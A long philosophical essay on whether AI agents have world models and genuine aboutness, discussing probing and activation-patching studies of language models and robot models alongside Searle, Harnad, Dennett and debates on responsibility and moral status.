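To recover the probability, the engineers ask the robot either-or questions. Suppose the goal is to turn left at the junction ten times and to satisfy one of two conditions. The robot can beep at the start and then get through to the charger at most r times, or flash a light at the start and get through more than r times. It can't control whether the corridor is open, so its best policy is to pick the likelier condition:

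Getting through at most 8 times in 10: probability 0.26

Getting through at most 9 times in 10: probability 0.65

An optimal robot will therefore flash its light when r is 8 and beep when r is 9. Switching at this point implies that the probability of the corridor being open is between about 0.84 and 0.93. With 100 trips, the robot would switch at 90, and the range would narrow to between 0.894 and 0.904. The engineers need only the robot's first move in reply to each question, so it never has to make the trips. A less capable robot might switch a little early or late, so the limit on the error depends on δ.

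The theorem doesn't cover the robot's original task, because that task has one reward and ends after one choice. Richens and colleagues prove separately that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next move. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that is. The robot can therefore choose perfectly at the junction using a table with two cells and no model of the corridors.

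Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents can't fully observe. For partly random agents, δ must be below one half, and the estimate is less accurate.

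Neither result implies that the agent uses the model. A traveller with directions between every pair of addresses in a town could draw a street map from them, but she could also follow the directions without drawing one. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

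Unlike a belief, the recovered model also can't be badly wrong, because the theorem applies only to agents that succeed. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent acts well by the standard of its own model, and the same method recovers that model, including its errors. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model, which is what needed to be shown.

### A language model in a grid

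Researchers have to examine the activity inside an agent to find out what information it uses. Raghu Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent received a whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and replied with one move at a time.

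The grids had five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze without loops. There were ten grids of each kind and ten attempts at each grid. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the mazes.

The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them a quarter turn, transposing them, or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. An agent with a habit of heading right, like the one that ran past the coin, would have done worse on many of the altered grids.

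A key caused more problems. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

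Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt also explained that keys open doors, which might have had the same effect. The behaviour doesn't show whether the model treated the key as a means of opening a door that wasn't there or as something worth having.

### What the probes found

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about the world from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity just before and just after its written reasoning. They trained probes to predict what was in each square of the grid, and called the result a cognitive map.

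The best probe classified around 70% of squares correctly using activity from a middle layer before reasoning, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, classified 39.1% correctly on those grids. The best probe's maps usually marked the squares that held the agent and the goal, but they also marked neighbouring squares and showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, its top estimate of each position was less than two squares off on average. After reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%.

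Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a sensible route from its own earlier guesses. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using the model's activity before reasoning and 66.5% using the activity after, compared with 25% for guessing. The activity before reasoning was more useful for predicting longer sequences. With it, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next move.

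They also checked whether the model's moves made sense on its decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal there. The smallest and largest grids compare as follows:

| Measure | 7 × 7 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that were optimal in the real grid | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| Mistakes in the real grid that were optimal on the map | 48.3% | 60.1% |
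| Mistakes on the map that were optimal in the real grid | 86.6% | 61.1% |

Across all sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. This would be the kind of misrepresentation that a theory of aboutness needs.

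The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a mistaken move will sometimes fit a slightly displaced map by chance. On open ground, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal. Moves that didn't fit the map usually fitted the real grid, which suggests that the model contained information the probe missed. Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to having chosen a single position for the agent and the goal on a blurred map. Allowing several candidate positions made more of the moves fit, but it would do so for almost any set of moves.

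### Why decoding is not enough

A probe can find information that the agent never uses. The colour of the corridor walls affects the robot's camera image, so a probe could probably read it from the robot's early layers even if the colour made no difference to how the robot drove. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that when an image and a text conflicted, researchers could decode the visual information from vision-language models whether or not the models' answers relied on it. A powerful probe may also compute the answer for itself from raw information that the agent leaves unprocessed.

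Researchers therefore need to change the state and see whether the action changes to match. According to *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), if an internal pattern stands for object A, replacing it with the pattern for object B should make the model behave as if B were there. A common method is *activation patching*, in which researchers record activity during one run and copy it into another. The engineers could record the robot's state when the charger is on the left and copy it into a run where the charger is on the right. If the robot uses this state to locate the charger, it should turn left even though the charger is on the right. Some other change in behaviour would prove little, because damaging a network also changes what it does.

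Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a successful use of probes by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to decode which pieces were on which squares. When researchers changed the activity for a black piece to match that for a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

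Arghal and colleagues had less success. Their donor runs used grids with the agent or the goal in a different place, so that a different move was best. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, while patching every layer at once always did. But replacing the activity for the grid symbols at every layer is close to giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't isolate a map. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the activity they decoded affects the choice. They suggest that the information may be spread across layers, but the decoded activity may also play little part in the choice.

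The clearest evidence of an internal plan comes from a smaller network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle that involves pushing four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained a linear probe on the agent's internal activity to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. This probe was far more accurate than a similar one trained on the board itself, so it was not simply solving the puzzle.

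Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The agent extended these paths from both ends and abandoned routes that wouldn't work. Bush and colleagues could make the agent carry out a different plan by editing its activity to represent that plan. They call the agent model-free because nobody gave it a world model. For the decision-based account, though, it is closer to the model-based robot, since it predicts the long-term effects of its moves and chooses accordingly.

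### Changing what a robot represents

The most relevant interventions are on *vision-language-action models*, such as the open model OpenVLA, which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) reports that probes can find information in the model about how one situation changes into the next. *STAGE* (2026) shows that such a finding may reveal little about how the model acts. A linear probe could read the target object from OpenVLA's activity. But when the researchers copied activity for a different target into one layer, the movement shifted towards the one for the new target in only 37 of 100 examples. On average, it ended up slightly further from the new target's movement. The researchers caution that this preliminary check doesn't prove that the model ignores the information.

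Other researchers have changed how robots behave by altering the robots' internal activity. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes fixing the activity of chosen units. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) pushes a robot's internal activity towards patterns typical of successful runs. These interventions can show that the activity affects behaviour without showing what it represents. For example, a pattern that usually accompanies success could reflect either a steady grip or the position of a cup.

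*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) goes further by separating which object the robot selects from where it reaches. Suppose the first run has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. In the donor run, the fruits are swapped and the instruction is to pick up the banana, so the arm should reach left in both runs. The researchers then copy a state from the donor run into the first run. If that state stands for the banana, the arm should now reach right, where the banana is in the first run. If it stands for the donor's target location, the arm should still reach left.

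The researchers carried out over 775,000 interventions on three models, called π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Activity at the noun in the instruction, in the early to middle layers, determined which object the model selected. Activity in later layers carried the location and redirected the arm. They measured the effect as:

shift = movement of the planned path towards the other object's path / full distance between the two paths

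A shift of 0 means the patch had no effect in that direction, and a shift of 1 means the arm would follow the other path. In MolmoBot, the part that produces movements has 36 connections to the part that processes images and words. Patching only the connection at layer 24 gave a shift of more than 0.5, and patching three neighbouring connections gave nearly 0.7. The same three-connection patch gave over 0.7 in π0.5 and over 0.4 in MolmoAct2.

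These figures describe the paths the models planned at the start of each task, not completed movements. But the researchers also trained a version of MolmoBot with only three of the 36 connections. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the full model. After equal retraining, a version that kept only layer 24 succeeded in 44.5%, and one that kept only layer 12 in 17.8%. The movements therefore depend on information from that part of the network.

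Engineers could use the same design on the robot at the junction. Swapping the charger and the parcel showed whether the robot sought the left side or a blue box, but the only evidence was its choice. Patching could show which internal state is responsible for that choice, and whether the robot represents the box's identity separately from its location.

### From a map to a belief

An intervention may show that a state is about the charger being on the left without showing whether the robot believes this or has it as a goal. Chalmers holds that understanding an AI system means finding its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition would still leave open whether it is a goal, a judgment or a supposition.

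He proposes a long-term project called *thought logging*. A program would take the computational facts about a system, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes over time. For the model-based robot, the log might read:

- Judgment, with probability 0.9: if I turn left, I will reach the charger.
- Goal: my battery is charged.
- Goal: I turn left.

The idea goes back to 1974, when the philosopher David Lewis asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them. Those facts include what happens inside the head, whereas Dennett's observer relies on behaviour. Nobody knows a brain that completely, but engineers can read every number in a neural network.

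Existing methods supply only parts of a log. Probes can read belief-like states, but researchers must choose the propositions in advance and know when they are true. It isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals. A *sparse autoencoder* re-expresses a network's activity using a few active units out of millions. In the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, one such unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. That unit may indicate a concept, but not a proposition about the bridge. Models that reason in writing produce propositions directly, but their stated reasons are often not their real ones.

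Editing a proposition can also have narrow effects. Researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would usually make that connection, so the edit seems to have changed something less than a belief.

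A reliable log could help show whether GPT-OSS-20B judged that the useless key would open a door or had the key itself as a goal. Direction of fit suggests how engineers might distinguish a belief from a goal in the robot. If they show the robot that the charger has moved to the right, its belief that the charger is on the left should change, but a goal of reaching the left side should remain, and the robot should keep going there.

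Chalmers deliberately sets a low bar for what counts as an attitude. He includes map-like states, which can be accurate without having the structure of a sentence, and says that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching a different one. Researchers can therefore study a machine's goals and judgments without first deciding whether it has a mind. But an entry in the log would not show that the machine has beliefs the way people do.

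### Content or only structure

A map that guides an agent must share some structure with the agent's surroundings, but that doesn't determine what the map is about. The model that Richens and colleagues recover is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, so it fits the robot's building and any other building with the same layout and the same blocked corridors. GPT-OSS-20B's map fits the arrangement of symbols in its prompt, the grid they describe, and a real floor with walls in the same places.

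According to Chalmers, most theories of content narrow down what a state represents by *information*, meaning what the state correlates with under the relevant conditions, or by *use*, meaning the behaviour it drives. Probes provide evidence of information, and interventions provide evidence of use. In the robot arms, information and use both pick out the same object, since the state at the noun varies with the fruit named in the instruction and directs the arm to that fruit wherever it is. This is a better reason to call the state a representation of the banana than any resemblance in structure. The case for GPT-OSS-20B is weaker, because single-layer patches had no effect and its moves only changed the text of the next prompt. Chalmers says it is tricky to decide whether a language model's attitudes are about words or also about the world.

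A sceptic can still describe every successful intervention without mentioning content. When the engineers copy "charger on the left" into a robot whose charger is on the right, the robot drives to the parcel instead. We naturally say that its map was wrong, but the sceptic will say that the map was a bad match for this corridor, just as a key can be a bad match for a lock without being false.

The sceptic's description leaves out why the robot has a map with an entry for the charger. On the accounts that tie content to learning, the map is wrong either because the entry failed in its learned function or because the robot would correct it after the wasted trip. If any of these accounts is right, a map that the robot learned and uses has content as well as structure. Patching can't settle which account is right, because the robot that got its numbers by accident would make the same wrong turn.

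## Whether a robot's aboutness is its own

Suppose a robot passes every test so far. It stops driving to the charger as soon as a charge becomes worthless, searches the workshop when the charger is missing, and turns the wrong way when engineers patch its map. A critic can accept all this and still say that the robot's states are about chargers only in the way that a label on a jar is about jam. The label means "jam" because people use it to mean that. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, as opposed to the original or intrinsic intentionality that a human thought seems to have on its own. This objection concerns only aboutness, so the critic can still accept that the robot turns left on purpose.

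### The man in the room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) contains the best-known version of the complaint. Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could infer that he didn't eat it, although this is not in the story. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

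Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. Its rules specify which symbols to hand out in response to others, and identify them only by their shapes. The people outside refer to one batch as a story, another as questions, and the symbols he hands out as answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the rulebook as a program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program can never be enough for aboutness, because a program has "a syntax but no semantics".

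A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger.

### Adding wheels and a camera

The robot at the junction has a camera and wheels, which Schank's program lacked. Some of Searle's critics argued that a computer-controlled robot would have genuine understanding, unlike Schank's program, if it could see, move about and hammer nails.

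Searle points out that this reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough, since it adds causal connections with the world. He then puts the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He follows the same kind of rules as before and understands no more than he did.

The man could also do the junction robot's learning. He receives a slip of paper that, unknown to him, indicates a blue box on the left. Following the rulebook, he multiplies 0.9 by 10, subtracts 3, sees that 6 is greater than 4, and hands out the slip that turns the wheels left. When another slip indicates that no current is flowing, he lowers the 0.9. He has carried out every step by which the robot predicts, chooses and learns, without finding out that there is a corridor.

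This shows that the man has no thoughts about the charger, but it doesn't follow that the robot has no states about it. A person can think about something even though no single cell in her brain does. Searle's answer to the systems reply is also less effective here. On the accounts that tie content to past learning, the robot's state B is about current because it led the robot to current on past trips. Even if the man memorised all the robot's numbers, the corridor and those trips would still be outside his head.

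Accounts that base aboutness on past learning are compatible with Searle's main conclusion that running the right program is not enough by itself. A robot that got its numbers by accident would run the same program as a trained robot, but these accounts imply that its states are about nothing. They differ from Searle's account on what else is necessary.

Searle thinks a robot's aboutness would be its own only if the robot had the causal powers of a brain, or equivalent ones. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might have the necessary powers, and calls this an empirical question. But he doesn't identify the powers, so engineers wouldn't know what to look for in a robot.

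He also admits that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would naturally assume that it had states about the world. He thinks we should give up this assumption once we learn that a program explains the robot's behaviour. He says we assume dogs have such states because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of similar stuff to us. The first reason seems weak. A complete account of a dog's nerve cells might also explain its behaviour without mentioning beliefs, and few people would then conclude that the dog had none.

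Understanding Chinese may also be too high a standard for the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a robot might have a dog's consciousness, desires and beliefs without understanding language.

### Learning from a dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) compares a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The entry for "zebra" consists of the characters for "horse" and "stripes", and looking those up leads only to more characters. Someone who already spoke another language might eventually work out what the characters meant, but someone learning Chinese as a first language would go from definition to definition forever without understanding any of them.

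The *symbol grounding problem* is the problem of how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, rather than only for the people who interpret it. Harnad proposes to connect symbols to the senses in three stages:

1. The system forms *iconic representations*, which are copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. It can compare these to tell how alike two things look.
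2. It forms *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that distinguish one category from others. These allow it to identify a horse as a horse, and a name for the category can then serve as a symbol.
3. It combines the names. If it can already recognise horses and stripes, the description "horse with stripes" allows it to recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

Sensors provide the input for the first stage, and the second stage depends mostly on learning. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn the relevant features from examples, with feedback about the correct names.

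The robot could do something similar if it had learned to recognise boxes and the colour grey. Engineers could tell it that the new charger was a grey box, and it could find the charger without having seen it before. Its symbol for the charger would then be linked to things it can recognise, as well as to other symbols.

Harnad thinks meaning requires more than sensors and learning. He says that an image in a camera doesn't mean the thing it shows, and that a set of category names is only an "inert taxonomy" until the system can combine them into propositions. By this standard, the robot's state B has no meaning if it only turns on for blue boxes and starts the wheels. The standard seems right for words but too strict for aboutness in general, since an animal may see something as food without being able to form a proposition about it.

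Feedback about names also comes from people who already know what the names mean, so a critic could say the network borrows its meanings from them, as AlexNet seemed to borrow its function from the people who labelled its pictures. The robot avoids this problem because its feedback is electric current.

Harnad's final test requires a system to identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to, as well as a person could. If it can, he thinks its symbols have meanings that don't depend on an interpreter. He adds that passing the test doesn't guarantee "subjective meaning", but is as close as we can hope to get.

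### A vending machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett replies instead that human aboutness is derived too. He starts with an American vending machine that accepts quarters. When a quarter passes its tests, the machine goes into a state we can call Q. A metal slug sometimes puts it into Q as well, and people call this a mistake. But nothing inside the machine makes it a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters and certain slugs. It counts as a detector of quarters because its makers and owners intend it to be one.

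Panama's quarter-balboa coins from 1966 to 1984 were made from the same metal stock as American quarters, and a standard vending machine couldn't tell them apart. Suppose a drinks company in Panama chooses the machine to detect quarter-balboas. State Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If an American quarter produces Q, that is now a mistake. If the machine had reached Panama by accident, Q would at first have meant nothing there, although people might soon have found a use for it.

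Most philosophers would accept that there is no hidden fact about what a vending machine's internal state represents. Dennett applies the same reasoning to people. He imagines a planet with "schmorses", which look just like horses but are a different species. Someone who has unknowingly travelled there sees a schmorse and takes it for what he has always called a horse. Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about whether he has a false belief about a horse or a true one about a schmorse. Dennett thinks there is no such fact, just as there is none about the vending machine.

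Dennett then asks the reader to imagine sleeping in a capsule until the year 2401. To keep the capsule safe, the reader builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. However clever those plans are, the robot's purposes come from the reader's. Dennett thinks that people are in the robot's position, because natural selection designed them as survival machines for their genes. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) quotes a passage in which Dennett concludes that a shopping list in someone's head is no more intrinsically about groceries than a written one.

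Many philosophers dismissed the comparison with survival machines as too radical. Dennett (1994) recalls in *Postscript, 1994* that this astonished him, because he considered the biology behind it uncontroversial.

### Whether the distinction disappears

Dennett's argument depends on natural selection explaining human aboutness in the way that a programmer's design explains a computer's. Nanay doubts that it does, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, one with a useful mutation. That one survives and passes the mutation on, while the other dies young. Sober says that mutation and inheritance explain why the grandchild has the trait, and that the other offspring's death plays no part in the explanation.

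Karen Neander replies that selection does help explain traits that build up over many generations. Nanay also acknowledges that Dennett might need to explain only why humans in general have states about the world, not why any one person does. But he thinks Dennett relies on a disputed claim about what selection can explain.

The robot's learning doesn't face this difficulty, because its own successful trips help to explain why this particular robot now turns left.

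Calling human aboutness derived has a simpler problem. A label on a jar gets its meaning from people who intend it to mean "jam", but natural selection doesn't intend anything. Dennett himself raises the awkward point that genes seem clearly to have only the appearance of aims. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, he defends the idea that a process can produce a well-designed thing without knowing how to make it. But if a mindless process can produce states that are about the world, those states don't get their aboutness from an earlier mind, so it is original in the sense that distinguished thoughts from labels.

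Dennett's argument therefore still leaves a distinction between states whose content depends on someone's intentions or interpretation and states that get their content in some other way. Both people and robots could have states of either sort. The name painted on the robot's side gets its meaning from people, like the label on the jar, but state B got its role from what happened in the corridor and might keep it if nobody ever looked inside the robot.

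Suppose the vending machine has a sensor that can tell the coins apart, and it has to buy its own electricity with the coins it accepts. Whenever a coin fails to buy electricity, the machine adjusts its tests. In Panama it would learn to reject American quarters if nobody there would take them as payment. Its new standard would come from the failed purchases, even if its owner still thought of it as a machine for American quarters.

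This is close to Dennett's view of robots. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he agreed with the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman that Edelman's robot had intentionality "as real as any on the planet". But someone who thinks aboutness requires consciousness will not accept that a history of learning could give a robot aboutness.

### Aboutness and consciousness

On the *phenomenal intentionality* view, original aboutness comes from conscious experience. When someone sees a red apple, part of what the experience is like for her is that an apple seems to be in front of her. Supporters argue that this is enough to give the experience content, since it presents the world as being a certain way.

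In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended the view with the example of a brain in a vat that has all the same experiences as an ordinary person. The brain has never encountered an apple, but it sometimes seems to see one on the table, and it is wrong. They concluded that the brain and the person share a kind of content that doesn't depend on their surroundings or history, though they accepted that other content does, such as which particular apple a thought is about. Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have since developed versions of the theory, and Mendelovici even identifies original intentionality with consciousness.

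One attraction of the view is that thoughts seem to have definite objects. The robot's learning never quite settled whether B was about the charger or about any source of current. A person thinking about a charger seems to know that she is not just thinking about some source of current. But experience may not be able to settle every such case, since thinking about a horse presumably feels the same as thinking about a schmorse.

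If the view is correct, no behavioural test result could by itself establish that a robot has aboutness of its own. Devaluation shows what affects the robot's choices, and moving the charger shows what the robot is looking for, but it seems that a robot could pass these tests whether or not it had conscious experiences. Patching doesn't solve this problem, since it only reveals more about what causes what inside the robot. The tests could still provide evidence if there were a well-supported theory of which mechanisms produce consciousness, but that theory would have to come from elsewhere. The view still allows that a conscious robot might have original aboutness.

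The usual objection concerns beliefs that aren't conscious. A woman in a dreamless sleep still believes that her sister lives in Lisbon, and her belief is still about Lisbon. At any moment, almost everything a person believes is outside her consciousness. Supporters of the view have answered in different ways:

- Searle later argued that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious.
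- Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has the content that an ideal interpreter would give it, so its aboutness derives from a conscious mind.
- Mendelovici denies that such states have original intentionality, and explains ordinary beliefs of this kind partly by what people are ready to accept as their own views.

Each of these replies raises a difficulty. Searle has to explain why the sleeping woman's belief is about Lisbon now, when it only has the potential to become conscious. On Kriegel's answer, the robot's map could have the same kind of derived aboutness as many human beliefs. Mendelovici has to say that most of what guides people through the day lacks the kind of aboutness the theory was meant to explain. These difficulties don't refute the view, but they make it less obvious that an unconscious robot's map differs in kind from an unconscious human belief.

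### Sampling from a distribution

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Joseph Keshet brings the question of original aboutness together with moral responsibility. His argument about language models has four premises:

1. Only an agent whose actions express its commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Commitments of this kind require intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
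3. This sort of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard their actions as their own.

He concludes that language models can't be morally responsible for what they produce, although people can still judge it to be right or wrong.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, which may look like free choice. Keshet argues that randomness makes an output harder to predict but does not make it the model's own.

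The robot can also choose by sampling. If turning left is worth 6 and turning right is worth 4, a standard rule is:

probability of left = exp(6/T) / (exp(6/T) + exp(4/T))

A higher temperature, T, makes the choice more random. The robot turns left 98% of the time when T is 0.5, 88% when T is 1, and 73% when T is 2. Raising the temperature doesn't give the robot more control over what it does, so Keshet is right that sampling doesn't amount to choosing.

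But sampling doesn't rule out choosing either. Before the random draw, the model-based robot got its values of 6 and 4 by comparing the outcomes it predicted. A language model might give the word "left" the same 88% probability just because "left" often followed similar sentences in its training text. The draw would be the same in both machines, so whether a machine is choosing depends on where its probabilities came from.

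Keshet answers that they come from statistical patterns in human writing. During training, he says, a model learns to predict the next token of an existing text and doesn't sample. This describes only the first stage of training. In the reinforcement learning that now often follows, a model samples its own answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn reward. Keshet extends his argument to models that write out their reasoning, saying that they still produce tokens according to learned patterns. That is true, but those patterns could still reflect what the model's earlier answers achieved.

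### Aboutness and commitment in the robot

Keshet limits his argument to systems that learn by next-token prediction and produce outputs by sampling, so it doesn't apply directly to the robot. His reasons for denying that language models have intrinsic intentionality come largely from Searle and Harnad. For example, he argues that a model trained only on text has no access to anything outside its system of symbols. He accepts that newer models also take in images and sounds, but cites evidence that these models often rely too heavily on text and describe things that aren't there.

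The robot learns from electric current and blocked corridors, so the argument about text doesn't apply to it. Whether it has intrinsic intentionality depends on which part of Keshet's definition matters more. He says a state with intrinsic intentionality has its meaning independently of outside interpretation, and has it "for the subject that entertains it". On the accounts that tie content to learning, state B meets the first condition. If meaning for a subject requires consciousness, learning to find the charger doesn't show that B meets the second. Keshet says he is neutral about what intentionality ultimately consists of, but he can't use his premise to exclude the robot until he says what the second condition requires.

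The premise about commitment applies to the robot more clearly. Someone who intends to keep a promise can later recognise that she has failed, and can admit it or decide that she should never have made the promise. When the robot finds the corridor blocked, it registers an error of −9 and lowers its estimate. It doesn't regard the wasted trip as something it did and has to answer for. Engineers could bring a robot closer to commitment by building it to keep to its plans and to tell its own movements from an accidental push, but it would still need to be able to judge its actions by a standard it accepts.

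Learning from success and failure therefore helps much more with aboutness than with commitment. This suggests Keshet could reach his conclusion about responsibility without the disputed premise about intrinsic intentionality. If a machine can't regard its actions as its own, by his standard it isn't responsible for them, even if its states are about the world.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that advanced language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from what the models appear to do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and infer the mental states that these activities ordinarily involve. Answering a question, for instance, normally takes knowledge, and knowledge involves belief. They reject the idea that a system can't think because it is "just" predicting tokens. A person's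 brain is, in the same sense, just cells sending signals, and this doesn't show that she has no beliefs.

That is a good reply to any argument that infers a model's lack of reasons directly from its mechanism. Keshet's answer to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, has a related weakness. He objects that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful, but most functionalists also care about the causes in between. But Cappelen and Dever's starting point is part of the dispute. If "answering" implies understanding, Searle would say that the man in the room only seems to answer questions about hamburgers, and if it only means producing suitable symbols, it doesn't imply belief. Their argument is strongest as a challenge to critics to say what else they require and to apply the same requirement to people.

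### Responsibility

Keshet concludes from his argument that responsibility for what language models do stays with their designers, users and the institutions that deploy them. If the robot scuffs the floor or blocks a fire exit, the people who built it and sent it down the corridor are responsible. Courts and employers can accept this without deciding whether state B is about chargers.

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, gives a reason to deny that the robot is responsible even if its aboutness is its own. A reinforcement learning agent learns which actions bring reward, but something other than this learning has to determine what counts as a reward. If an agent gets more reward for cheese than for grapes, it may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently when it could have had cheese. Likewise,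 an agent whose reward function favours bad outcomes can't knowingly and competently choose good ones over them. Sripada concludes that such an agent isn't truly responsible for what it does.

Adding randomness wouldn't help, for the same reason that sampling doesn't create choice. A designer could let the agent learn its reward function, but the agent would then need a fixed higher-level reward function to judge which reward function was better. Rewarding an agent for doing whatever morality requires doesn't avoid the problem either, because another agent might start with a reward for doing whatever serves its own interests.

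This argument might wrongly rule out human responsibility too. Sripada accepts that people aren't truly responsible either if they are reinforcement learning agents, which he regards as an open empirical question. Many philosophers would instead reject the requirement that responsible agents be able to revise their most basic aims. We can praise a parent for looking after her child even if she could never knowingly choose to abandon the child. Keshet's standard allows for this, because it requires an agent to respond to reasons and regard its actions as its own, but doesn't require it to choose its aims from scratch.

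### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Someone who smashes the robot wrongs its owner, but she wrongs the robot only if it has moral status. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, explores whether agency could give a machine this status. He describes agency along five dimensions, and the model-based robot does well on most of them:

| Dimension | What it involves | Model-based robot |
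|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Pursuing some states and avoiding others; at a high level, choosing by the value of outcomes | High |
| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt and relying on what it has learned | Fairly high |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | High in its own building |
| Planning | Learning that one step is useful for a later one | Some, in the longer corridor |
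| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that it can reflect on | Little or none |

Dung uses "intentionality" to mean acting for reasons, a demanding form of purposeful choice. An agent would have it, he says, if it had beliefs that it could combine flexibly and correct, and if it could reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them. He thinks some present or near-future model-based systems might meet the conditions for belief. But he counts comparing predicted outcomes as a form of goal-directedness, so this alone doesn't place the robot on the intentionality dimension.

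Dung notes that on the dominant view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think a form of agency could be enough without it. Dung doesn't commit to their position, but he uses his dimensions to work out which form they might need. An agent with no goals has no interests that come from its agency. Having goals is not enough, because the goals may not matter to the agent. Planning gives an agent interests in its future, which could make it worse to destroy the agent, but only if its interests already count morally. The ability to reflect on its interests and endorse them seems more promising, because an agent that does this takes an attitude of care towards them.

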